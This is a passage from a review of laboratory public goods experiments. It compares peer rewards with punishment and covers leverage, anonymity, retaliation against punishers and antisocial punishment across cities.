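In *The Carrot or the Stick*, Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2002) tested a smaller game in which a proposer suggested how to split $2.40 and a responder could then pay to raise or lower the proposer's earnings. Players kept the same role throughout and never met the same partner twice. Rewards alone had little effect on how much proposers cooperated, punishment alone had some, and the two together had a dramatic effect. Responders' willingness to pay for rewards also depended on whether they could punish. With only two players, there is no shared pool and no one else to leave the cost to, so the game provides little evidence about second-order free riding. Its results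 do agree with Sefton and colleagues' finding that rewards and punishment work best together.

### Why rewarding faded

Sefton and colleagues estimated that players contributed about one more token in the next round for each token of reward, but only about a tenth of a token more for each token of punishment. These are statistical associations within a short game, but they suggest that players gave up on rewards even though rewards were raising contributions.

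Players who cannot track one another have little to gain from exchanging rewards. Suppose Anna pays 10 cents to reward Ben for a high contribution. In the next round, Ben sees three contributions in a new order, so he doesn't know which one is Anna's. He also doesn't know that she rewarded him. If he wants to repay her, he has to guess. Even if he guessed correctly, Anna would only get her 10 cents back, because at a leverage of 1 each cent spent on a reward gives the recipient one cent. The two could reward each other in every round for the rest of the game and neither would be better off.

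Anonymity weakens punishment less than it weakens reward. A free rider who loses money after holding back can avoid the loss next time by contributing, even without knowing who imposed it. Once free riders contribute, punishers can stop paying to punish, but rewarders must keep paying to sustain cooperation.

The rewards in this experiment were also poorly targeted. The players who contributed most gave the most rewards, so much of the money moved among people who were already cooperating. Sefton and colleagues observe that a reward system arguably needs low contributors to reward high ones. Players who contributed far more than the others also received no more in rewards than those who contributed slightly more than average, so players had little reason to contribute more than a modest amount.

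Jana Vyrastekova and Daan van Soest tested the value of the reward separately, in a game where players shared a common resource that they could overuse. Rewards helped sustain cooperation when the recipient gained more than the giver paid, but not when the recipient gained only the amount paid. The two studies that did most to make rewards look ineffective used this second arrangement, a leverage of 1, which put rewards at a serious disadvantage.

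### Leverage or anonymity

The experiments had conflicting results for punishment as well as rewards. Fehr and Gächter found large gains in contributions, Sefton and colleagues found uncertain gains, and Walker and Halloran found none. The table shows how differently they set up the same basic game.

| | Fehr and Gächter | Sefton and colleagues | Walker and Halloran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 4 | 4 | 4 |
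| Rounds with rewards or punishment | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Leverage | About 4.4 for light punishment of a free rider, 1.5 for the heaviest | 1 | 1 |
| What a complete free rider gains | 12 units | 30 cents | $5 |
| What it costs others to cancel that gain | 4 units | 30 cents | $5 |
| Contributions with neither tool | 19% (strangers), 38% (partners) | 43% | 53% |
| Contributions with punishment | 58% (strangers), 85% (partners) | 59% | 52% |
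| Contributions with rewards | No rewards | 59% | 48% |

Leverage, the amount a target loses for each unit the punisher spends, accounts for most of the disagreement about punishment. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a single contributor could cancel a free rider's entire gain by spending 4 units. Sefton and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which Fehr and Gächter varied leverage. Contributions drifted slightly downwards at a leverage of 1 and rose to nearly 100 percent at a leverage of 3. *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (2008) varied both the cost to the punisher and the loss to the target in an unusually large pool of participants. It found the same pattern, with cooperation lasting only when punishment cost the punisher little and took much from the target.

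Higher leverage did not reliably raise players' earnings. An earlier version of the same study, *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation* (2005), found that players earned least in the conditions where punishment promoted cooperation. In the most extreme case, a repeated game with a leverage of 50, players contributed almost everything and rarely punished. They still earned less than they would have without punishment, because a few punishments of that strength are enough to wipe out the gains from cooperation.

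Increasing the size of rewards relative to their cost does not seem to be enough to make them work between people who will never meet again. Halloran (2006), *Essays on Institutions for Facilitating Cooperation in the Provision of Public Goods*, reports a follow-up to the one-round experiment that doubled the size of rewards and punishments relative to their cost. Contributions rose significantly with the stronger punishment, but there was no strong evidence that they rose with the stronger reward. Zhang's master's thesis, *The Boundaries of Reward Mechanism*, also made rewards cheaper in a one-round game and found no gain in contributions or group earnings.

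These results fit the idea that rewards depend on repayment, which is impossible in a single round whatever the leverage. But they don't show that anonymity is the cause, because a one-round game removes three things at once: the chance to recognise a benefactor, to meet them again, and to learn that contributors get rewards. In the experiment by Sefton and colleagues, players can meet again and can learn that contributors get rewards. But the rewards create no wealth, so even a player who could recognise a benefactor would have had nothing to gain from exchanging rewards with them.

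Rewards may have failed in the early studies because players were anonymous or because rewards were worth too little relative to their cost. To separate these explanations, experimenters would need fixed groups, rewards worth more than they cost, and fixed labels for players in only some of the groups. If rewards lasted only in the labelled groups, anonymity would be the cause. If they lasted in all the groups, their low value in the early studies would be enough to explain the failure. The labelled groups would also be more like offices and neighbourhoods, where people normally know who did them a favour.

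## Experiments where players stay together and can be tracked

In 2009, Rand and colleagues removed the low leverage and the anonymity at the same time, so their experiment cannot show which of the two had limited the effect of rewards. It does show how rewards compare with punishment without either limitation.

### The 2009 experiment

The 192 players came from colleges and universities around Boston and played at Harvard Business School in February and March 2009. Each group of four played the 20-unit game for 50 rounds. The instructions didn't give the number of rounds, so nobody could plan to free ride in the last one. Players received $15 for showing up and a dollar for every 125 units they earned, so contributing nothing in a round earned a player about 10 cents more than contributing all 20 units.

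Sixteen groups played the basic game. In the other 32, each round had a second stage in which each player chose one action towards each of the other three players. Ten groups could punish or do nothing, eleven could reward or do nothing, and eleven could do any of the three. The instructions labelled the options A, B and C and did not describe any as a reward or punishment.

The table shows how contributions changed and how many groups reached full contribution at some point. The p values give the probability of a change at least that large if contributions varied only by chance.

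| Second stage | Groups | Contributions, round 1 to round 50 | Groups that reached full contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Fell (p = 0.028) | 4 |
| Punishment | 10 | No significant change (p = 0.18) | 8 |
| Reward | 11 | Rose (p = 0.036) | 8 |
| Both | 11 | Rose (p = 0.033) | 9 |

Rand and colleagues compared earnings over the second half of the game, both as a share of the maximum possible and in units.

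| Comparison, second half of the game | Share of maximum earnings | Net earnings in units |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment and no second stage | Punishment higher (p = 0.013) | Punishment higher (p = 0.013) |
| Reward and no second stage | Reward higher (p = 0.048) | Reward higher (p < 0.001) |
| Both and no second stage | Both higher (p = 0.023) | Both higher (p = 0.001) |
| Reward and punishment | No significant difference (p = 0.67) | Reward higher (p = 0.001) |
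| Both and punishment | No significant difference (p = 0.46) | Both higher (p = 0.005) |
| Both and reward | No significant difference (p = 0.40) | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |

Players also rewarded more and punished less as the game went on. In the experiment by Sefton and colleagues, by contrast, spending on rewards had almost vanished after ten rounds.

### What happened inside the groups

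The paper's supplement reports results for each group separately. Of the 16 groups without a second stage, four reached full contribution, seven stayed at intermediate levels, and five fell to zero.

One punishment group settled on full contribution almost immediately and punished only five times in 50 rounds. Seven more reached it by punishing in the first few rounds or whenever free riding reappeared. The remaining two punished a lot but never reached full contribution.

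Four of the reward groups reached full contribution, and their members all rewarded one another in every round. Another four contributed fully with fewer rewards, so full contribution did not require everyone to reward everyone. Two groups stayed at a middling level in both stages. In the last group, contributions failed, but three of its six pairs of players kept rewarding each other.

Eight of the groups that could both reward and punish ended up contributing and rewarding in full, and they punished at most 5 percent of the time. One group kept contributions high only by punishing throughout. In another, contributions dropped to zero early and recovered after 40 rounds, when members began to reward one another more. Contributions in the last group stayed below 10 units.

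Players used different standards for punishment and rewards. They punished people who gave less than the group average, however much those people gave. In the reward groups, only people who contributed between 16 and 20 units were more likely than not to receive a reward. A group in which everybody gives 5 units would therefore see little punishment, because nobody is below average, but also few rewards. Rewards push a group towards full contribution, while punishment mostly holds people to what the group already does, and average contributions don't show this advantage of rewards.

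In the punishment groups, players who gave more than the average were punished more often than players who gave exactly the average (p = 0.011).

### When players could do both

In the groups with both tools, Rand and colleagues looked at which one went with success. Their fitted equation for a group's average earnings is:

net earnings = 18.7 + 12.7 × reward frequency − 7.9 × punishment frequency

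The numbers make sense if frequency is the number of rewards or punishments each player gives per round, from 0 to 3. The predicted earnings of a group that always rewards and never punishes are then 56.8 units, close to the true maximum of 56. In that case, each reward directly adds 8 of the 12.7 units to the group's earnings, and only about 4.7 can come from anything else, such as higher contributions.

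A second analysis avoids this problem by looking at contributions. For each group, Rand and colleagues calculated how likely members were to reward people who gave at least the group average and to punish people who gave less. Groups that were 10 percentage points more likely to reward contributed about 2.2 units more per player (p < 0.001). Groups that were more likely to punish did not contribute significantly more or less (p = 0.69), and they earned somewhat less (p = 0.066). The link between rewarding and contributions held in an analysis that gave less weight to extreme groups. It also held after adjusting for first-round contributions, so it probably doesn't just reflect some groups having more generous members from the start.

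The direction of causation is less clear. Players withheld rewards from people who gave little in absolute terms, so an average contributor in a low-contributing group would seldom get one. Low contributions could therefore cause a low rate of rewarding, and adjusting for the first round does not rule this out. The analysis also rests on ten groups, two of which did badly. The eleventh group always contributed fully, so it never had a free rider to punish. The analysis counts only the punishments that players carried out, so it misses any effect of the threat of punishment.

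Having both rewards and punishment was no better than having rewards alone, but Sefton and colleagues and Andreoni and colleagues found that the combination did best. Perhaps punishment could add little here because eight of the eleven reward groups reached full contribution without it.

### Where the extra money came from

The lowest-earning reward group earned more than the highest-earning punishment group. Even the reward group in which contributions to the pool failed earned more than punishment groups that completely solved the public goods problem.

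If four players contribute nothing to the pool and give half of all possible rewards, each earns 20 + 3 × 0.5 × 8 = 32 units, as much as perfect contributors earn when punishment is the only tool. No reward group gave fewer than half of the possible rewards. The earnings gap therefore comes largely from the 8 units that each reward creates, and it would have appeared even if rewards had not raised contributions.

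Rand and colleagues defend this feature as realistic because people often help others at a cost well below what the help is worth, for example by helping a friend move furniture or taking an extra shift for a sick colleague. That is plausible, but neighbours can swap favours whether or not they also share a public good. To show that the extra income came from rewards sustaining cooperation, the experiment would have needed groups that played only the reward stage, with no pool. It had none, and Rand and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether players would have rewarded or punished each other more or less without the public goods game.

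The experiment had too few groups to establish the other finding, that rewards sustained cooperation as well as punishment did. It did not detect a difference (p = 0.67), but that is not evidence that there was none. With 10 groups in one treatment and 11 in the other, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 times the typical spread between groups, so it would usually miss moderate differences in either direction. The shares of groups that reached full contribution were also similar, at eight of ten and eight of eleven, but they come from the same small samples.

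Equal percentages of the maximum payoff also do not imply equal behaviour. A group that contributes nothing and does nothing in the second stage gets 62.5 percent of the maximum under punishment (20 of 32 units) but 36 percent under reward (20 of 56), so reward groups had to do far more to reach the same percentage.

### Withholding a reward as a penalty

Rewards and punishment also overlap, because denying someone a reward is itself a penalty. A full contributor who gets a reward from each of the other three players receives 36 units a round, and losing all three rewards reduces that player's earnings by as much as three punishments would. In research on repeated games, economists call a period of refusing to cooperate a "punishment phase". The economist Mancur Olson called benefits that only contributors receive "selective incentives".

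Punishing someone costs 4 units, though, while withholding a reward saves 4. The player who withholds it loses out only later, if the other player stops rewarding too. Mutual retaliation also does less damage when players withhold rewards than when they punish. Two players who stop rewarding each other each lose 8 units a round compared with before, while two players who punish each other each lose 16 compared with leaving each other alone.

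Rand and colleagues suggest that in ordinary life people may mostly punish one another by withholding benefits, and that this may harm relationships less than an outright attack. They knew of no experiment that tested the idea directly. If they are right, their result supports kindness over severity less strongly than the title *Positive interactions promote public cooperation* implies. It would show that a penalty works when it takes the form of a lost benefit.

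### Reciprocity between pairs

Everyone in a group saw what each member contributed, but players saw only the second-stage actions aimed at them. Players could therefore build a reputation for contributing but not for rewarding or punishing, so the experiment tests direct reciprocity rather than reputation models such as Hilbe and Sigmund's. Rand and colleagues consider this limited visibility a strength, because full transparency is hard to achieve in the real world and turned out not to be necessary.

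They also argue that rewards failed in earlier studies because players could not track one another, and that people punish less readily when their targets can identify them and retaliate. Their experiment varied neither condition, so the argument depends on a comparison with earlier studies. Those studies also differed in leverage, in the number of rounds and in whether players knew when the game would end, and any of these differences could have made rewards work better in theirs.

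The data are equally ambiguous about retaliation. Free riders who wanted revenge might well have targeted high contributors, who were the most likely punishers. That would explain why above-average contributors received extra punishment, but so would some players' resentment of anyone who made them look stingy. Other researchers have tested retaliation directly by letting players punish back in some groups but not in others.

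### Punishment over 50 rounds

The length of the game also matters for punishment. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested whether punishment had looked wasteful in earlier experiments because they were too short. Groups of three stayed together for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment, and knew the length in advance. Each token in the pool paid 0.5 to every member, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target, according to the University of Nottingham's announcement of the results, *The benefits of punishment* (2008).

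Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, gives figures for the 207 participants.

| Effect of allowing punishment, per player per round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +3.6 tokens | +9.6 tokens |
| Net earnings | −4.7 tokens | About +3 tokens |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much players lost to punishment. An extra token from every player adds 0.5 tokens to each player's earnings, so the extra contributions were worth 1.8 tokens a round to each player in the short game and 4.8 in the long one. Punishment must then have cost each player about 6.5 tokens a round in the short game but less than 2 in the long one.

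The longer game gave the costs more time to pay off, but it also changed how players behaved. Yong reports that in the first ten rounds, players who expected 50 already contributed more and punished less than players who expected ten. They seem to have behaved well because they knew they would have to live with the consequences. In Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter says that over a long game punishment "just works as a threat", so players rarely have to use it. Average earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round, when players had nothing more to fear. Some still paid to punish free riders in that round, and Sefton thought they did so out of emotion.

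The 30-round experiment by Engelmann and Nikiforakis also included groups that played by the 2008 rules, which hid punishers' names and gave players new numbers every round. In the first 15 rounds, players with and without punishment earned almost the same, 23.55 and 23.53 units. In the last 15, players with punishment earned 27.69 and those without it earned 22.67 (p = 0.028), partly because punishment fell by about 70 percent between the two halves. Over all 30 rounds the difference was not significant (p = 0.15), so the benefit of punishment depends on the group lasting long enough to recover its early losses.

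The punishment groups in the 2009 experiment also earned more in the later rounds than groups without a second stage, even though their members could see who had punished them. Rewards therefore did better than punishment in a setting where punishment worked fairly well.

### Fixed groups and changing groups

Choi and Ahn (2013), in *Strategic reward and altruistic punishment support cooperation in a public goods game*, compared rewards and punishment in fixed groups and in groups that changed at random every round. In fixed groups, they found no distinguishable difference in cooperation between rewards and punishment. In changing groups, punishment worked much better than rewards. Because both results come from the same study, the contrast is better evidence than a comparison between laboratories.

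Cooperation in the fixed groups also dropped more at the end with rewards than with punishment. This is expected if people reward others mainly to get something back, because a reward in the last round brings no repayment. Choi and Ahn found that strategic motives were stronger among players who rewarded.

Changing the groups, however, both stops players from recognising someone who rewarded them and makes them unlikely to meet that person again. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* emphasises recognition, noting that rewards have done better in repeated games where players can identify one another.

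### When players reward their friends

*Carrots without Bite* (Stoop, van Soest and Vyrastekova, 2011) separates the effect of recognizing other players from the effect of meeting them again, and its results complicate the case that being able to identify players matters. The experiment used rewards with a leverage of 3 and three kinds of group. In the first, the same players stayed together with fixed labels. In the second, they stayed together, but their labels changed every round. In the third, the groups changed too.

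Their game was a public bad, in which each player's effort harms the others, as when several people fish the same lake. Each of the five players divided a fixed amount of effort between the shared activity and a safe alternative. The more effort the group put into the shared activity, the less each unit of it earned. In this kind of game, N players who care only about their own money each put in 2N/(N + 1) times the amount that is best for the group, which is about 1.67 times for five players.

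After each round, or twice per round in some sessions, players received tokens that they could keep or send to others, and a token was worth three times as much to the recipient. Stoop and colleagues expected rewards to work with one reward stage and fail with two, because a second stage might draw attention from the lake to the exchange of tokens. Rewards failed in both cases. Groups with fixed labels sent many tokens, and more as the game went on, but they managed the shared resource no better than groups without rewards and did worse than selfish players were predicted to do.

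Early in the game, players formed lasting pairs who sent each other tokens round after round. Their choice of partner had little to do with how anyone had treated the shared resource. A player who punished an overuser by withholding tokens would have given up a profitable exchange, while the whole group would have shared the benefit.

The same conflict exists in the 2009 game. A player who breaks off a mutual exchange of rewards with a free rider loses 8 units a round until it resumes. If the free rider gives in and contributes fully, the player gains 8 units a round from the pool. The player profits only if the improvement lasts longer than the break, while the other two members gain the same 8 units without giving up any rewards. So withholding rewards is also subject to second-order free riding.

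Stoop and colleagues suggest that rewards worked in the 2009 game but not in the public bad game because the rules for giving them differed. In the 2009 game a player could give each partner only one reward per round, so anyone who wanted the full benefit needed rewards from all three of the others. In the public bad game, players could send all their tokens to one person, so one reliable partner was enough. Something similar seems to have happened on a small scale in the 2009 reward group that stopped contributing while half of its pairs kept exchanging rewards. The two games also differ in group size and in the shape of the dilemma, so the rules for giving rewards may not be the whole explanation.

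In an earlier experiment by Vyrastekova and van Soest, rewards with a leverage of 3 sustained cooperation although players could respond only to what others had done in the current round. This counts against the view that rewards work only when players can track one another. Stoop and colleagues argue that once players can follow individuals over time, they reward those who rewarded them and ignore the shared resource. Tracking can therefore give players a reason to reward others, but it can also make rewards less effective by changing who receives them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether players need the goodwill of the whole group.

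### Rewards paid out of a tax

Rewards do not need high leverage if they don't depend on players choosing to pay for them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Endogenous rewards promote cooperation*, tested this with 64 students in Beijing, in 16 fixed groups of four. After each round of the 20-unit game, the computer put 20 percent of everyone's earnings into a fund. Each player then divided 30 points among the other three members, and the fund paid out according to the points. Players could not keep their points, so giving them away cost nothing, and nobody could leave the rewarding to others. The whole fund went back to the group, so the rewards did not add to the group's total earnings.

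The tax reduces the gain from free riding from 12 units to 3.2 but doesn't remove it. If all four contribute fully and share the points equally, each earns 32 units. If one withholds everything and receives no points, that player still keeps 80 percent of 44 units, or 35.2.

Half of the groups played ten rounds without the fund and then ten with it, and the other half did the reverse. The table also shows net earnings calculated from the average contributions.

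| Rounds | Order | Average contribution | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rewards | First | 9.25 | 25.6 |
| With rewards | Second | 14.39 | 28.6 |
| With rewards | First | 10.71 | 26.4 |
| Without rewards | Second | 6.58 | 23.9 |

Rewards raised contributions in both orders (p = 0.008 each time). Contributions tended to rise over time with the fund and fall without it. On average, players gave 15 points to the highest contributor among the other three, 10 to the next and 5 to the lowest. High contributors earned much less than the rest of their group in the basic game, but only slightly less with the fund.

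Yang and colleagues think this last effect explains the upward trend. Many people adjust their contributions towards those of the group. In the basic game, the most generous members see that they earn the least and cut back, which leads the others to give less too. With the fund, generous members lose little, so they can keep giving, and others follow. Yang and colleagues estimated these habits from the players' choices and simulated groups with a mixture of types. In many simulations, contributions rose with the fund and fell without it.

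Yang and colleagues prove that selfish players could settle anywhere from zero to about 11.1 units, depending on how players share out the points. Groups that started without rewards later averaged well above 11.1 units, while groups that started with rewards averaged slightly below it. Watching cooperation decline may have made the groups that started without rewards readier to use the fund well.

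Yang and colleagues say that in theory peer rewards must fail unless reputation supports them, and they cite the 2009 experiment and Milinski and Rockenbach's *On the interaction of the stick and the carrot in social dilemmas* (2012) for cases where it does. Their fund avoids this problem but needs someone with the power to collect the tax. When they let another set of players choose among three tax rates, the players settled on 20 percent.

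## Experiments on retaliation against punishers

When players have fixed labels, they can return favours and also retaliate against those who punished them. The 2009 experiment did not establish how much the risk of retaliation deters punishment.

### Adding a chance to hit back

Nikiforakis had already run the first experiment on the question, with students at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the winter of 2003–04. They played the 20-unit game and then a punishment stage that he copied from Fehr and Gächter. He added a third stage in which only players who had just lost units could act. They could pay to punish the players responsible, at the same prices. Labels changed every round, so players could retaliate only in the round in which they were punished.

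Six groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with both punishment and counter-punishment. Three other groups had punishment only.

| Partner groups | Average contribution, all ten rounds | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Punishment and counter-punishment | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Punishment only | 14.8 | 12.5 |

Punishment still raised contributions when players could retaliate (p = 0.028), but contributions then fell round by round, and in the last round 54 percent of players contributed nothing. The table somewhat exaggerates the damage from allowing retaliation, because the three groups with punishment only were already more cooperative, averaging 6.4 units in the rounds without punishment.

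Among strangers the gain was smaller and less reliable. Contributions rose from 4.0 to 6.8 units in one session and from 3.2 to 5.8 in another, but fell from 3.6 to 2.5 in the third. Contributions averaged 10.4 units in a separate session that allowed only punishment.

Partners earned less with punishment and counter-punishment than with no punishment in six of the ten rounds, and strangers earned less in nine. The gap closed only towards the end, when almost nobody still contributed or punished. In the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), Nikiforakis concludes that cooperation breaks down because cooperators become less willing to punish free riders.

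His third stage allowed only revenge. With a second chance to punish, contributors can also punish people who let free riders off. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, tried to separate these two uses. They had 120 students in Rennes play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with player labels that changed every round. Players in most groups could punish twice per round, and the versions differed in what players learned between the two chances. Six groups played each version.

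| Version | What players learned after the first punishment stage | Average contribution | Points each player spent, first stage | Points each player spent, later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No second punishment stage | 15.5 | 1.51 | – |
| No Revenge | Who had punished the others, but not who had punished them | 16.2 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Full Information | Who had punished whom | 10.6 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
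| Revenge Only | Who had punished them | 7.2 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Six stages | Who had punished whom, with five punishment stages | 9.9 | 1.62 | 2.49 |

Letting players take revenge cut contributions by more than half compared with the baseline (p < 0.01). Net earnings fell to 19.9 units a round, about what players would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Players also used the second stage to punish those who had punished less than others did, but this raised contributions only slightly, and the increase was not significant. When players could do both, contributions were lower than in the baseline, although the difference was only borderline significant (p < 0.10).

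Groups with five punishment stages earned the least. Their players assigned 4.1 points a round on average, against 1.5 in the baseline, and earned less than the 20 units each would have kept if no one had contributed or punished. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because groups within the same version differed widely. In Revenge Only, for example, one group averaged 2.2 units and another 16.0.

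### Fear of revenge and revenge itself

Counter-punishment can hurt a group in two ways. Contributors who expect it may not punish free riders. When it does happen, it costs both sides money and may discourage its target.

The first evidence that people feared retaliation is how little they punished. Nikiforakis's partner groups had much more free riding than Fehr and Gächter's, so contributors had more reason to punish, yet they did so significantly less often. They punished at 91 of 720 opportunities, and by the last rounds the average group saw fewer than one punishment per round. Those who did punish assigned 2.2 points on average, compared with 1.7 in Fehr and Gächter's partner groups, so fear seems to have less effect on how hard people punish than on whether they punish at all.

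In Rennes, players who knew that everybody would see their punishments spent 0.46 points on punishment in the first stage, compared with 1.51 in the baseline, even though they faced more free riding. This visibility cannot explain the whole drop, because first-stage punishment also fell to 0.65 in the No Revenge groups, where nobody learned who had punished them. Players in those groups could put off punishing until the second stage. They may also have feared retaliation based on guesses, since people there tended to hit back at whoever had punished the others most heavily, apparently assuming that the same person had punished them.

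Balafoutas and colleagues isolated the fear of retaliation in a game played only once. One player could take money from another, and a third could pay to punish the taker. According to the summary in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016), when takers could retaliate, many did, and the third players punished much less. The takers did not behave more selfishly, however, so less punishment does not always lead to more free riding.

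Revenge was less common than the fear of it might suggest. In Nikiforakis's experiment, subjects retaliated against 30 percent of punishments in the partner treatment and 25 percent in the stranger treatment. The partner groups had about 27 acts of revenge in 60 group rounds, or fewer than one every two rounds. When partners did retaliate, their revenge was harsher than the punishment in 41 percent of cases and equal to it in 44 percent.

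Revenge can also make high contributors give less. In the Revenge Only groups, each punishment point a high contributor received in the second stage was associated with a contribution about 0.8 units lower in the next round. Denant-Boemont and colleagues did not find this in the other versions, where second-stage punishment might have been for something other than revenge.

Punished free riders were also less likely to raise their contributions. In Fehr and Gächter's partner groups, 89 percent of punished players gave more in the next round, compared with only 30 percent in Nikiforakis's. He suspects that free riders noticed that contributors were reluctant to punish and expected cooperation to collapse anyway. The Rennes results cast some doubt on this, because low contributors there still raised their contributions after first-stage punishment in all three versions with two punishment stages.

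Punishment can therefore still work when somebody delivers it. When players have one chance to retaliate, the larger problem seems to be that too few of them punish. With five punishment stages, players punished as much in the first stage as baseline players did, but the exchanges of punishment that followed used up their earnings.

### Why people hit back

In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) obtained players' reasons in writing from online team chats. They recruited 336 students at the University of York for 15 rounds of the 20-unit game. Each group had four players, who were individuals in some groups and teams of three in others. Before every decision, team members chatted for a minute and then each submitted a number, and the median became the team's choice. Some groups of each kind had no punishment. In the others,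 players could punish with a leverage of 3 and then retaliate at the same price.

Groups with punishment contributed somewhat more, but none of the differences in average contributions was significant (the smallest p value was 0.119). The results for earnings were similar. Punishment did stop the decline over time seen in the other groups, both for individuals and for teams. With 10 to 12 groups in each treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain.

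Most first-stage punishment went to players who had contributed less than the group average, and they lost about five times as much to it as the others did. Players who punished low contributors lost an average of 1.9 points to counter-punishment, while those who punished high contributors lost 2.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.695). Among teams, those who punished low contributors lost slightly more (p = 0.068). Players did not seem to consider whether they had deserved to be punished before they retaliated. Because most punishers targeted low contributors, most of the retaliation fell on people who were defending cooperation.

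To learn why teams punished and counter-punished, Kamei and Tabero had two coders independently match the teams' chat logs to a list of possible motives. They kept only the motives on which the coders agreed reasonably well. Teams punished others for contributing less than the average, and out of anger or enjoyment. Only an emotional wish to retaliate against a team that had punished them predicted counter-punishment.

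The design probably favoured emotional revenge over strategic revenge. Labels changed every round, so a team could not use revenge to deter a particular opponent from punishing it again, and revenge had little strategic value. Where people can recognise one another, some revenge may be a deliberate attempt to deter punishers. The chat logs don't rule that out, but they show that people will take revenge without such a reason.

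### Longer feuds

In a ten-round experiment published in 2011, Nikiforakis and Engelmann let players decide how many punishment stages each round had, so retaliation could continue for as long as both sides wanted. According to Andrighetto and colleagues, heavy feuds across rounds were rare because players took care not to start them. When players kept the same identities across rounds, so that feuds could carry over, they became much less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation and earnings were lower than in groups where nobody could retaliate.

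Katrin Fehl and colleagues (2012) compared pairs with larger groups. In a two-person prisoner's dilemma, players seldom punished, and vendettas, in which two people keep retaliating against each other, were rare. In a public goods game, players retaliated often. They were especially likely to start a vendetta when the first punishment was unjustified or hard to interpret. A few players waited until the last possible moment to punish, seemingly to avoid retaliation. Contributions still rose, so vendettas do not always cancel the effect of punishment.

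Players have less need to punish in pairs than in larger groups, because a player who stops cooperating hurts only the partner who deserves it. In 2008, Anna Dreber, Rand and two colleagues studied pairs who played together repeatedly. In each round a player could cooperate, refuse, or pay to make the other player lose a larger amount. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who punished most tended to earn the least.

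Bad luck could explain part of that pattern, because someone who keeps meeting uncooperative partners earns less and has more reason to punish. But when a partner refused to cooperate, high earners mostly refused in return, while low earners were more inclined to punish. These results apply best to pairs, because a player in a larger group cannot withhold contributions from a free rider alone.

Feuds cost more when losses in one round reduce what players can contribute in later rounds. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017), in *The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games*, let earnings carry over, so each player's wealth at the end of one round was the most they could contribute in the next. Nine groups played 20 rounds with punishment and fixed labels, and nine played without punishment. Average final wealth did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.73).

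In groups with punishment, the first few rounds mattered most. When all the high contributors punished in the first round, retaliation usually followed soon after, and groups with early retaliation tended to finish poorer (p = 0.063). First-round contributions predicted final wealth in groups without punishment but not in groups with it. The one group that hardly punished anyone until the last rounds ended up no richer than a typical group without punishment. Rockenbach and Wolff conclude that groups do best when they punish patiently.

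The evidence is thin because it comes from only nine groups. Rockenbach and Wolff also counted a player's punishment of someone as retaliation if that person had punished the player in the previous round, but some of these punishments may have been for low contributions.

When players have fixed labels, a separate counter-punishment stage can have almost no effect on contributions. Andrighetto and colleagues had 192 students in Valencia play in fixed groups with fixed labels. For ten rounds in the middle of the game, groups that could punish and counter-punish contributed 10.0 units on average, compared with 10.7 in earlier groups from the same laboratory that had punishment but no counter-punishment stage (p = 0.86).

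A likely reason is that when labels are fixed, a player who wants revenge can wait for the next round and take it in the ordinary punishment stage. If so, punishment with fixed labels always carries a risk of revenge, whether or not the experimenter adds a stage for it. Groups can still cooperate despite that risk, since most punishment groups in the 2009 experiment, which also had fixed labels, reached full contribution at some point in their 50 rounds.

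### Antisocial punishment in 16 cities

Some players punish people who contributed at least as much as they did, which is known as antisocial punishment. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter measured it with the same experiment in 16 cities around the world. Groups stayed together, and players did not learn who had punished them. Participants in different cities punished free riders about equally, but antisocial punishment varied widely. It was largely absent in Boston and Nottingham and substantial in the Turkish and Arabic-speaking cities. In some places, players punished high contributors as much as low ones. Where antisocial punishment was common, the option to punish raised cooperation little. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

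One proposed explanation for antisocial punishment is that free riders who have lost money to punishment suspect the high contributors and take revenge on them in the next round. Consistent with this, in the combined data from all the cities, players who received more punishment in one round assigned more antisocial punishment in the next.

*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) questions the revenge explanation by analysing each city separately. The link between antisocial punishment and punishment received in the previous round was significant in only two, Samara and Seoul, of the eight cities with low or moderate contributions and a lot of antisocial punishment. It was significant in five of the cities with high contributions and little antisocial punishment. If revenge were the main cause, the link should be clearest where antisocial punishment is most common.

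The same article reports a new experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Some groups stayed together, while in others no two players met more than once. Revenge against a particular person makes sense only in fixed groups, so revenge should produce more antisocial punishment there. But players spent about the same on punishing cooperators in both conditions, and their spending was unrelated to the punishment they had received in the previous round.

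Only 3 to 5 percent of the Haifa players punished cooperators and nobody else. Most antisocial punishment came from people who punished anyone whose contribution was higher or lower than their own. In the data from the 16 cities, such players made up 55 percent of participants in Athens and 10 percent in Boston. They seem to be enforcing conformity to a local norm, which generous contributors break as much as stingy ones.

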